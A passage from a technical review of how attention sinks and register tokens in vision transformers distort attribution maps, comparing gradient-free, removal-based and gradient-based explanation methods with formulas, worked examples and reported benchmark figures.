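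| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeroed | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The rows other than zeroing show that the models need something register-like in those positions, but it does not have to come from the image being processed. Zeroing alone makes the registers look indispensable because it does not test this distinction. Base-size models gave the same pattern.

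Two controls support this. Zeroing four random patches instead of the registers lowered the small models' accuracy by at most one point, so the loss of four tokens does not by itself explain the effect of zeroing the registers. Replacing the class token with the mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, so mean substitution can detect a dependence on image-specific content.

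Parodi and Segado's blog post *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (2026) places the zeroing of the registers at the final layer, but according to the paper's methods section, the replacement happens after every block, starting with block 1. The paper must be right, because no attention layer follows the final one, so zeroing the registers' output there could not affect the class token or the patches.

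Repeating the change at every layer helps explain the damage. A zeroed register still receives attention, because layer normalisation turns the vector of zeros into a learned offset, which gives the register a key and a value. But these differ from the keys and values the model was trained with. By the last layer of DINOv3, zeroing had shifted the attention patterns by a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions that is 0 when they are equal) of 0.177, compared with 0.001 for replacement with the mean.

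The result also limits what we can conclude from probes. A probe on a single DINOv3 register predicts the ImageNet class with 50.1% accuracy, yet replacing all four registers with averages does not reduce performance. The class information in high-norm patches may be just as dispensable, but this is a conjecture, because Parodi and colleagues replaced only registers, in small and base models, and tested only frozen features.

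*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already tried mean substitution on larger models. Fixing every register to its average at every layer left DINOv2-g's accuracy at 87.0% and lowered DINOv2-L's from 86.3% to 86.2%. In CLIP ViT-L, zeroing just the two largest activations at layer 13 lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages hardly changed it. Jiang and colleagues replaced the token altogether. Zeroing the neurons that produce high norms hurt performance, but giving each attention head one constant key and value recovered the loss.

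The result for DINOv2-g is hard to reconcile with Lappe and Giese, who found that the model's class token draws mainly on the registers in the last layer. If the registers supply most of the image information, freezing them should hurt performance. But the information may have other routes through the network. Lappe and Giese left the class token's skip connection out of their comparison, and a network whose registers are frozen from the start may gather in the class token what it would otherwise have stored in the registers. Registers could then carry information about the image without being necessary for it.

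Such tests can easily mislead, as when *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) concludes that registers matter about 150 times as much as high-norm patches. The paper applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few learned features, to layer 8 of DINOv2-S. Deleting the five most active features lowered the similarity of the model's representations to the originals by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches. Deleting the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the damage hardly depends on which features are deleted and probably comes from pushing the registers outside their normal range, as zeroing does.

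They also report that replacing two registers with the mean lowers the similarity by about 0.5. In the same model, Parodi and colleagues replaced all four with the mean and still measured a similarity of 0.959. The choice of mean might explain the conflict. One register points in a very different direction from the other three, so an average across registers would be an unusual value for any of them. The 0.31% for high-norm patches is also hard to interpret, because Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms. This method yields that many "outliers" in any model, whereas Darcet and colleagues found outliers in the output of DINOv2 only in the Large size and above.

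## Attribution without gradients

A gradient-free method explains a fixed model using only forward passes. Its main practical advantage is lower memory use. Computing gradients requires storing every layer's intermediate results, which takes almost twice the GPU memory of a forward pass, according to *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023).

Some gradient-free methods correct the attention map and need one pass. Others remove parts of the image and record how the output changes, which takes from about fifty to several thousand passes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, treats these as separate families. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes removal methods as often highly faithful because they probe the model directly. Sinks can distort the results of both families, since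 a token scores too high in an attention map when many others attend to it, and too high in a removal test when the network can't run without it.

### Dropping tokens and weighting by value

The smallest correction is to leave out the special tokens, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does with the class token of ViT-B/16. This requires no extra computation and removes a sink on the class token, but it leaves sink patches. Removing those patches as well is correct only if they are null sinks.

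The result of attention rollout depends on when the special tokens are removed. Removing their entries after multiplying the layers' attention matrices keeps every path that passed through them. Deleting them from each layer's matrix before multiplying, as Rola did to study attention among patches, also removes patch-to-patch paths through the class token and leaves no class-token row to plot.

Value weighting avoids having to decide in advance whether to delete a sink patch. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector that the weight applies to:

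$$m_i = \frac{A_{Ci}\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_{Cj}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

The only extra work is saving the value vectors during the forward pass. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the product in the numerator for the image tokens of a vision-language model. It combines this product across layers and heads, typically with more weight on the later layers.

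In the four-token example, the class token gives S, O and B attention weights of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If the values of O and B are equally long, the map depends on the length of S's value as follows:

| Length of S's value, relative to the others | Share of S | Share of O | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 36% | 18% |
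| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

When S's value is one tenth as long as the others', S drops from the brightest patch to the dimmest. Fesser and colleagues call a sink null if this ratio is at most 0.2 and broadcast if it is at least 0.5. In this example, S is as bright as the background at 0.2 and is still the brightest patch at 0.5. If S is a broadcast sink whose value is as long as the others', weighting doesn't change the map.

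That correctly describes how much the class token receives from S, but it may be a poor guide to the image, because in the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, most of what a broadcast sink supplied was the same for every photograph. One could average the head's sink value over a few hundred images and subtract that average before measuring the length of the sink's value, so that only the part that varies between images counts. The map still would not show where in the image that part came from.

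When there are several heads, the result depends on whether we rescale their maps before or after combining them. Suppose one head puts 99% of its attention on a null sink with a value of zero and 1% on B, and another head puts all its attention on O. If we rescale each head's map to 100% before averaging, B and O get 50% each, although the first head contributes almost nothing. If we add the attention-value products first and rescale afterwards, B gets 1% and O gets 99%.

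Weighting by value length also ignores direction, so two long value vectors that cancel each other both add to the map. Value weighting can help only where null sinks are the problem. In DINOv2-g, these sinks occur mostly in the early and middle layers, so weighting should change a rollout of that model more than its last-layer map.

### Choosing layers before rollout

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* applies rollout to a limited range of layers. In its setup, a small device runs DeiT-Tiny, which has 12 layers, and must select which parts of a photograph to send to a server running the larger DeiT-III-Large.

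In DeiT-Tiny, the class token's attention is noisy in the early layers, settles on the main object in the middle layers and drifts towards parts of the background in the final ones. A last-layer map therefore reflects the drift, and a full rollout includes the early noise. The proposed remedy is to multiply only the attention matrices of layers 7 to 12, then take the class token's row and drop its own entry as usual.

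To find this range, the team had DeiT-Tiny pick the top 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches and measured how accurately the server model classified the image from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best. The same search gave layers 5 to 12 for DeiT-Small and 7 to 12 for DeiT-Base. In all three models, the selected range beat both last-layer attention and full rollout at the patch counts the application needs. It also roughly matched gradient-weighted rollout on DeiT-Small and DeiT-Base and exceeded it on DeiT-Tiny, while using a single forward pass.

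This is good evidence that the chosen patches are useful to another model, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, since DeiT-Tiny may have based its own prediction on different patches. The comparison also gives the method a small advantage because it uses the same measure used to select the range.

Choosing layers removes a sink only if the sink is confined to layers that can be left out. Starting halfway through the network skips the layers in which the class token is the main sink in several model families. But every range in the search ended at the last layer, because that layer directly shapes the class token that the classifier reads, so every range still included the drift towards the background. In DINOv2-L, the class token starts to concentrate on rogue patches at layers 18 to 20 and still does so in the final block, so no range that ends there can avoid them. In the four-token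 example, the choice of layers has no effect because all layers are alike.

### Statistical filtering

Averaging over heads can hide the signal from a head that picks out the object when many others don't. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) combine the heads only at the end. For each head number $h$, they add the identity matrix to that head's attention in every layer and multiply the results across layers to get a matrix $\hat A_h$. They then set each entry of $\hat A_h$ to 1 if it is at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean of the matrix's entries, and to 0 otherwise. To produce the final map, they multiply each filtered matrix by the largest entry of its original $\hat A_h$, sum the results, and take the class token's row.

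The method chains head 3 of one layer to head 3 of the next. This step is hard to justify because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and every head reads from the combined output of all the heads in earlier layers.

The method is almost as fast as plain rollout. On ViT-Base it took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.011 for rollout and 0.09 for AttnLRP, which propagates relevance backwards through the network. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Ayyar and colleagues compared the effects of deleting the highest-scoring regions first and the lowest-scoring first. Filtering scored 8.05, AttnLRP 8.69 and a random map 0.02. They also compared the maps with records of where people look. The filtered map's correlation with gaze was 0.45 on photographs of Mexican buildings and 0.60 on everyday scenes, compared with 0.41 and 0.55 for rollout. Agreement with human gaze makes a map more plausible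 to a reader, but it isn't evidence about what the model used.

None of these tests separates sinks from other bright patches, and the filter is likely to keep sinks because it selects rare, large values. In the four-token example with $K = 1$, only the class token passes the threshold. If we exclude the class token before computing the statistics, only S passes, and O disappears from the map. A head with a strong sink also tends to have a large maximum, so it gets more weight in the sum. Filtering suits a map with noise throughout, but on a collapsed map it can remove the remaining information about the object.

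### TokenRank and the steady state

A column sum counts every token's attention equally. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, argue that attention from a token that itself receives a lot should count for more, as a link from a popular page does in Google's PageRank. They treat the attention matrix of one head as a Markov chain, in which a walker at token $i$ moves to token $j$ with probability $A_{ij}$. TokenRank is the share of time the walker spends at each token in the long run:

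$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i A_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_j = 1.$$

To compute it, one starts from equal shares and multiplies by $A$ repeatedly until the shares stop changing. The first multiplication gives the column sums divided by the number of tokens. To guarantee a unique answer, Erel and colleagues give the walker a small chance of jumping to a random token, another device borrowed from PageRank. The method needs one forward pass and a little extra arithmetic. Adding the identity matrix, as rollout does, leaves the result unchanged, because a walker who sometimes stands still visits the tokens in the same proportions.

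The equation for $\pi_j$ also shows why a steady state can favour sinks. The share of a sink $s$ is a weighted average of the entries in its column, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If every token puts at least 30% of its attention on $s$, then $s$ gets at least 30% of TokenRank, whatever its value vector contains.

A sink that attends to itself does even better. Suppose every other token gives $s$ a share $p$, while $s$ gives itself a share $q$. Then

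$$\pi_s = q\,\pi_s + p\,(1-\pi_s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_s = \frac{p}{1 - q + p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the sink's TokenRank is 33%, but in a model with 257 tokens its column sum would be only about 10% of the total. This case is realistic, since *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found that patches in CLIP attend strongly to themselves just before they become sinks.

Lee and colleagues derive a related condition for matrices multiplied across layers. Let $C_s$ be the column sum of token $s$ in the product so far. If every one of the $N$ tokens gives $s$ at least $1/N + \varepsilon$ of its attention in each layer, then with equal weight on attention and the skip connection,

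$$C_s^{\text{next}} \ge \tfrac12 C_s + \tfrac12\,(1 + N\varepsilon).$$

The column sum starts at 1, and while it is below $1 + N\varepsilon$, each layer closes at least half the remaining gap, so six layers close more than 98% of it. Lee and colleagues note that early layers often don't meet the condition, but they observed the same accumulation under weaker conditions. Rollout and TokenRank therefore have the same weakness, since both add up indirect attention, which tends to end at sinks.

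In the four-token example, TokenRank equals the shared row of $A$, so S again gets 62.5% of the map after we drop the class token.

On real models, TokenRank ranks tokens somewhat better than a column sum does. Erel and colleagues blocked attention to the highest-ranked patches in the first half of the layers and recorded how quickly accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as a fraction of the original accuracy, so lower values mean that accuracy fell faster.

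| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Class token's attention | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Column sum | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The TokenRank masking test excluded the class token and registers. The class token ranked highest in almost every head and layer, and masking it made accuracy collapse. Masking a sink patch may also reduce accuracy because the model's heads lose the token they rely on, so a fast fall in accuracy doesn't show that TokenRank found the patches with the most image evidence.

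Stopping the walk early can work better than running it until it settles. In the image generator FLUX, Erel and colleagues started from a word and traced which image patches attend to it, directly or through other tokens. The overlap with the labelled object was 64.0% after one step, 70.2% after two and 63.3% after three. They explain that this reversed walk eventually settles on hubs, which are usually background.

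They also propose weighting heads by the second-largest eigenvalue of $A$, which is larger when the walker lingers in groups of tokens. A head whose rows are all equal, as in the four-token example, has a second eigenvalue of zero, so the weighting would remove the purest kind of sink head from the average. But a sink token that attends mostly to itself raises the eigenvalue, so the weighting would favour that head. In the example above, the eigenvalue is $q - p = 0.7$ if every row spreads its remaining attention in the same proportions. In the FLUX test, the weighting raised the overlap only from 70.0% to 70.2%.

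### Removing patches from the input

The removal methods started from a simple idea that works for any image classifier: hide parts of the image at random and see when the score drops. RISE creates small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them to the size of the image and runs the model on each masked picture. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 when mask $j$ leaves patch $i$ visible and $w_j$ is the class score for that picture, the importance of patch $i$ is its average score when visible,

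$$m_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}.$$

RISE typically needs thousands of forward passes. ViT-CX needs fewer because it takes its masks from the model's own patch embeddings and merges similar ones. Both methods have to fill the masked area with some pixel values, and a grey or black fill can itself shift the prediction towards some class.

A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so there is no need to fill anything in. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, remove patch tokens after adding the position embeddings and before the first layer. The procedure has four steps:

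1. Run the full image once and save every component of the patch tokens at every layer. Each component gives a pattern over the 196 patches.
2. Group these patterns into 1,024 clusters and turn each cluster's average into a mask that keeps the 98 highest patches.
3. Run the transformer on each set of 98 patches with the class token, and record the probability of the class.
4. Average the probabilities for each patch, as in the formula above.

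Each pass handles half the patches, so it takes less than half the compute of a normal pass. The paper reports good results with as few as 128 masks.

They compared the method with ten others on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure, the Pointing Game, is the share of images in which the attribution map's brightest point lies inside the box around the labelled object. It excludes images where the box covers more than half the picture. On ViT-Base, input sampling scored 82%, RISE with 4,000 masks 75%, ViT-CX 70% and rollout 13%. A combined score from adding and removing pixels in order of importance gave a similar ranking, with 0.42 for input sampling, 0.30 for RISE and 0.02 for rollout.

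The attention sinks of the full image have little direct influence on a map made by removing input tokens, because the tokens are removed before any sink forms. The network can then form a new sink among the tokens that remain. High-norm patches may affect which patches the masks group together, but the scores are computed from the network's output. Removing tokens at the input also ties each score to the pixels of one patch. If a sink in the sky passes on information about a bird, removing the bird's patches lowers the output score, so the map highlights the bird.

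Using class probabilities can cause a different error. In one photograph labelled "kite", the model was 99.8% sure that the bird was a bald eagle. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, but the map for "kite" highlighted the background, presumably because hiding the bird lowered the probability of "bald eagle" and raised that of every other class. With raw class scores, the "kite" map highlighted the bird, but the maps were less specific to a class.

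ViT-ReciproCAM masks features at a late layer. It keeps the features around one position at a time, blanks the rest and runs only the remaining layers, which saves most of the computation. Nearly all of its masks therefore blank any given sink patch. By that layer, tokens also contain information from other patches.

### Suppressing attention to a patch

AtMan (Deiseroth et al.) keeps all tokens in place and reduces the attention they receive. For each image token, it multiplies the attention scores in that token's column by 0.1 before the softmax, in every head and layer, and records how much the model's loss on the target output rises. An object usually covers several patches with similar content, so suppressing only one may change nothing. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the chosen token, in proportion to the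 similarity.

AtMan needs one forward pass per image token, plus one for the original output. In MAGMA, a model that writes text about images, an image has 144 tokens and the explanation took one to three seconds of computing, about ten times as long as a gradient method by Chefer and colleagues. Memory use stayed close to that of a plain forward pass. On 27,871 images with outlined objects, AtMan reached a mean average precision of 65.5% and a recall of 15.7%, compared with 58.3% and 11.7% for the gradient method. In MAGMA, the suppression happens in the language model, after the image encoder has finished. The team applied it inside the image encoder only in tests on another model, BLIP, where precision was 64.6%. These results may not carry over to a vision transformer used as a classifier.

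Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, but it changes the effect of suppressing a token by multiplying its score by 0.1. Suppose a sink has a score of 5.3 and the other 196 tokens have a score of 0. The sink gets half the attention, and suppression cuts that to 0.9%. If the sink has a score of 0 and the others have −5.3, the sink still gets half the attention, but suppression has no effect because its score stays at 0. Suppressing a token with a negative score increases its attention. Setting the score to minus infinity would avoid this dependence on the constant, but Deiseroth and colleagues found that complete masking gave unsatisfactory maps.

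When suppression does work on a null sink, it can make the sink look important. The attention moves to other tokens, so heads that were adding almost nothing start to add something. In the toy null task of Fesser and colleagues, zeroing the sink's value did no harm, but moving its attention to other tokens did. A rise in loss under AtMan can therefore mean either that the patch held evidence or that it kept a head from contributing.

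### When the removed token is a sink

Deleting a token inside the network has the same ambiguity. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, measured how large the effect is. Their method runs the network normally up to a chosen block $l$ and saves the tokens. It then keeps random square regions amounting to about 10% of the patches, removes the rest and runs the remaining blocks, 1,000 times over. The impact of patch $i$ is the average probability of the original prediction when the patch is kept, minus the average when it is removed:

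$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[p \mid i \text{ kept}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p \mid i \text{ removed}\right].$$

Running 1,000 draws at block 6 takes about as much compute as 47 full passes, because the early blocks run only once and each draw is short.

Every draw keeps the class token and the registers. In seven of the eight models tested, the resulting maps were similar at all depths and lay mostly on the object. The exception was SigLIP 2, the only model with neither a class token nor registers. TIPSv2, which was also trained on images and captions, was among the seven, so that type of training alone doesn't explain the exception.

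From about block 6, SigLIP 2 has a few patches with very high norms, which most draws remove. To test whether this was the cause, Wyatt and colleagues always kept the five patches whose norms were highest at the point of removal. They also did the reverse in DINOv3 by removing its class token and registers. The table gives the results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Off-box mass is the ratio of the positive impact outside the object's box to what an even spread would give, so 1 means no preference for the object. Stability is the share of draws that preserve the original prediction.

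| Model and change | Off-box mass, block 3 | Off-box mass, block 6 | Off-box mass, block 9 | Stability, block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 49.4% |
| DINOv3, class token and registers removed | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 3.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 8.7% |
| SigLIP 2, five random patches kept | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 11.7% |
| SigLIP 2, five highest-norm patches kept | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 36.6% |

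Protecting five of 441 patches moves most of the impact onto the object and makes the predictions far more stable. Protecting random patches doesn't have this effect, so it doesn't come just from keeping more tokens. Test-time registers, which move the high norms to an added token, gave a similar improvement at block 6.

When the sinks were not protected, the patches with the highest average impact in SigLIP 2 were in the corners of the image. These maps are faithful in one sense, because the prediction does collapse when the sinks are removed. But they show what the network needs to function, whereas a person looking at the heatmap wants to know which parts of the photograph supported the label.

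The result at block 3 is more surprising, because the sinks haven't formed yet. Only 3% of the five highest-norm patches in the final block are among the top five at block 3, compared with 80% at block 6. Protection helps anyway, apparently because it changes where sinks form after the removal. In the minority of draws in which a sink formed, it was one of the protected patches 92% of the time, compared with 14% when the protected patches were random.

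Protection keeps both the sink tokens and their content, so the experiment doesn't show that SigLIP 2 needs the content. Parodi and colleagues found that DINO models need the register positions filled, but that an average is enough. Replacing the five patches in SigLIP 2 with average sink vectors would test whether this also holds for SigLIP 2. Deleting a sink is not always harmful. Zeroing up to eight sink patches in the CLIP model described earlier left accuracy unchanged, but that model kept its class token and all its other patches.

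Protection leaves gaps in the attribution map because the five protected patches always stay in the network and so have no impact score. It also can't help at the input, where no patch has yet gathered information about the image. SigLIP 2's off-box mass there was 0.93 with or without protection, so removing patches before the first layer doesn't avoid the problem in this model. Input sampling keeps half the patches instead of a tenth, which may do less damage.

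ASAP can also merge the background around the sink into a single token instead of deleting it. On DeiT-Base, Lee and colleagues measured 81.7% accuracy with merging and 81.3% with deletion, compared with 81.8% for the full model. However, the merged token can't have a separate score for each patch inside it.

### Matching the method to the sink

The choice depends on where the sink is and what information its value vector carries. One can determine this before drawing any map by using the value-length ratio and the average-value substitution from the previous section.

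| Situation | Suitable method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sink on the class token or a register | Leave its entry out of the map | 1 pass |
| Null sink on a patch | Value weighting, adding heads before rescaling | 1 pass |
| Broadcast sink, nearly the same for every image | Value weighting after subtracting the average sink value, checked against a removal method | 1 pass, plus a few hundred once per model |
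| Broadcast sink with information from elsewhere in the image | Removing patches at the input | 128 to 1,024 short passes |
| Sink patches in a model without a class token | Removing patches at a middle layer with the sinks protected | About 50 passes |

For the last two situations, the right depth is a compromise. At the input, each token still represents its own pixels, but there are no sinks to protect. Halfway through the network, the sinks can be identified, but by then every token contains information from others.

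People sometimes prefer stable maps, which barely change when the image changes slightly. Englebert and colleagues measured stability by adding faint noise to the images. On ViT-Base, the maps changed by 0.144 for rollout and 0.156 for input sampling, so rollout was slightly more stable. Yet rollout's brightest point was inside the object's box in only 13% of images, against 82% for input sampling. A stable map can also be a good one. RISE maps changed by only 0.009, and their brightest point was inside the box in 75% of images.

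Sinks can make a map stable for the wrong reason, because noise changes the map little if the same few tokens dominate whatever the image contains. The extreme case is a fixed bright spot in the centre of every picture, which Ayyar and colleagues used as a baseline. This map is perfectly stable, and it beat a random map in their deletion test on ImageNet, scoring 1.26 to 0.02, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Agreement between removal tests repeated with new random draws has the same limitation. For SigLIP 2, maps from different draws at the same depth had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88, although the measured impact was hardly more concentrated on the object than if it had been spread evenly.

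## Attribution with gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one of its internal numbers changed slightly. A token can draw a lot of attention without affecting the score of the class being explained, in which case its gradient should be small. Gradient methods can therefore remove some, but not all, sinks from a map.

### What the gradient of an attention weight measures

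Let $y$ be the score of the class to be explained. In one head of the last layer, the class token receives $o_C = \sum_i A_{Ci} v_i$. With $g = \partial y/\partial o_C$, the direction of change in $o_C$ that raises the score fastest, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{Ci}} = g \cdot v_i .$$

The gradient is zero for a null sink because the value vector is zero. It is also zero if the value vector is long but perpendicular to $g$, and negative if the patch lowers the class score. The map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog" because $g$ depends on the class.

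Some methods use this gradient alone as the patch's score, and others multiply it by the attention weight. Suppose that in the four-token example, where S, O and B have weights of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the gradient is 1 for O and 0.1 for B. The shares of the map then depend on the gradient of S as follows:

| Gradient of S | S, gradient alone | O, gradient alone | S, gradient × attention | O, gradient × attention |
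|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 91% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 83% | 19% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 70% | 28% |

Multiplying gradients by attention can make sinks prominent in the attribution map again. In the CLIP model whose class token attended 56.5 times as much to the sinks as to regular patches in the final layer, a sink would outrank a regular patch unless the sink's gradient were below 1.8% of the patch's.

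The formula treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, although the softmax makes every row sum to one. The derivative with respect to the score before the softmax is $A_{Ci}\,(g\cdot v_i - g\cdot o_C)$. For a null sink this equals $-A_{Ci}\, g\cdot o_C$, which can be far from zero because moving attention off the sink would amplify the contributions of the other tokens. Methods that use the gradient with respect to the attention weight omit this effect.

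### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

Skip connections make relevance propagation unstable. If a token's old content contributes 1,000 to a sum and the attention output contributes −999, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Matrix multiplication, which attention also uses, doesn't preserve total relevance. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance after both operations to keep it bounded and preserve its sum.

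For each layer $\ell$ and each of the $H$ heads, let $P^{(\ell,h)}$ be the relevance that reaches the attention matrix and $\nabla A^{(\ell,h)}$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to that matrix. The map is the class token's row of $C$, without its own entry:

$$M^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot P^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = M^{(L)} M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(1)} .$$

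The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. Attention rollout has the same form but uses the plain attention weights instead of the bracketed term. The gradient makes the map specific to a class and removes connections that count against that class. A simpler version, which later papers often use for comparison, multiplies the gradient by the attention weights and skips LRP.

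On ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues erased 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Erasing the highest-scoring pixels first gave 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for last-layer attention, where lower is better. Overlap with object outlines was 62.0% for their method and 55.4% for rollout. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights still gave 59.9%, so most of the improvement in overlap came from the relevance scores.

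None of these tests isolates the effect of sinks, and the advantage over rollout may not extend to larger models. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) measured how the model's confidence fell as they deleted the highest-scoring regions. On ViT-Large, gradient-weighted attention scored 0.609, worse than rollout at 0.564 (lower is better).

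### LeGrad

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2025), in *LeGrad*, use the gradient alone, without multiplying it by attention. For a model with a class token, the procedure is:

1. Run the image through the network once and save the tokens after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final scoring step to the class token from each layer, as though the network ended there.
3. Differentiate each layer's score with respect to that layer's attention weights, and set negative gradients to zero.
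4. Average the results over heads and layers, and arrange the patch scores on the grid.

In *LeGrad*, each gradient passes through only the end of its own layer and the scoring step, so later layers can't distort it. On an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, the paper reports an area of 15.2 when erasing the highest-scoring pixels first, against 17.0 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. On an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a version that used only the last layer and kept negative gradients scored 20.8. Including all layers lowered this to 16.8, and also dropping the negative gradients lowered it to 15.2.

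According to the paper, register tokens often receive high attention but have near-zero gradients, because they stabilise the network's internal representations and don't directly affect the decision. The paper includes no measurements of these gradients. The OpenCLIP and SigLIP models it lists have no added register tokens, so "register" here seems to include background patches that take on the same role.

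A token with a supporting role can still have a large gradient, because the gradient depends on the value vector and the chosen class, as the formula above shows. Lappe and Giese found that the class token of DINOv2-g draws mainly on the registers in the last layer, so a classifier that reads this token could give the registers large gradients.

The visual examples are more informative. In a photograph with a basket, gradient-weighted attention barely highlights the basket and shows scattered peaks in the background, while LeGrad's map is cleaner. This is expected if the sinks have small gradients but receive enough attention to make the product of the two large.

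SigLIP is a clear exception. Every method tested on it, including LeGrad, highlighted background regions that stayed the same whatever the input. To correct this, the team computes a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and sets the original map to zero wherever the second exceeds 0.8. This removes spots common to all prompts, but it would also erase any object evidence in the same place. On a test of finding named objects, LeGrad scored 25.4 on SigLIP, compared with 7.0 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for raw attention. It is unclear how much of that lead depends on the correction.

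### Sinks in vision-language models

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that write text about an image. For each word the model produces, the method converts the language model's state at every layer into a score for that word and differentiates the score with respect to the attention on the image tokens. It gives more weight to attention heads whose largest gradient falls on the image rather than the text. To explain a whole sentence, it gives little weight to words such as "the", which the model can predict without the image.

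Bousselham and colleagues compared gradient maps with raw attention maps on several photographs. The attention maps had bright spots in plain background, and the gradient maps did not. They conclude that high-norm tokens have negligible gradients for words such as "cat" and "horse". Their evidence is one figure, without measured gradients. The method also filters heads, so the figure doesn't show how much the gradients contribute on their own.

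The quantitative tests measure the whole method and don't isolate the effect of sinks. On Pascal VOC photographs, the maps' overlap with the outlined objects in LLaVA-1.5 was 36.3% for DEX-AR, 24.2% for gradient times attention and 19.1% for attention alone. In PaliGemma, DEX-AR and gradient times attention were almost equal, at 23.6% and 23.3%. PaliGemma takes its image tokens from a SigLIP encoder, so SigLIP's persistent background spots might be part of the reason, but nobody has tested this.

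Some background highlights in these maps may be correct. For the word "train", LLaVA's map was brightest on the railway tracks, and for boats all the models' maps highlighted sky and water. The models may have learned to rely on these surroundings, which someone debugging them would want to know.

### When a gradient map still shows a sink

A broadcast sink keeps a high score if its value vector points in a direction that supports the class. That could easily happen in DINOv2-g, where Darcet and colleagues used probes to find class information in high-norm patches. The map would then still highlight plain background.

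The information doesn't have to come from the current image. If a sink adds nearly the same vector for every photograph and that vector raises the score for "bird", its gradient for "bird" is positive whether or not there is a bird. Subtracting a map for an uninformative prompt removes only the part that raises the scores of all classes. Subtracting the average sink value before taking the product with $g$ would also remove a constant bias towards one class.

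Tracing the score back through earlier layers can help. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the layers' matrices together, so it can follow information from the class token through a sink to the bird. The identity matrix in each factor still leaves part of the score at the sink. LeGrad averages separate layer maps and assigns the credit to the sink's position.

The network may also depend on a token whose gradient is small. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but deleting a sink is a large change that can disrupt attention throughout the network. The most direct check for a particular model is to record the gradients at the strongest sinks and at object patches for a few hundred images.

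### Unbalanced gradients and LibraGrad

Many gradient methods multiply each activation by its gradient and treat the product as that activation's contribution. If the products for all inputs $x_j$ and bias terms $b_k$ add up to the output, the contributions are complete:

$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that this holds for classical convolutional networks but fails in transformers, which multiply and divide activations by one another. Multiplication counts contributions twice, so the formula gives $2x^2$ for $f(x) = x^2$. Layer normalisation causes contributions to be undercounted. Doubling a token's vector leaves its normalised version essentially unchanged, so the products of activations and gradients cancel to almost zero.

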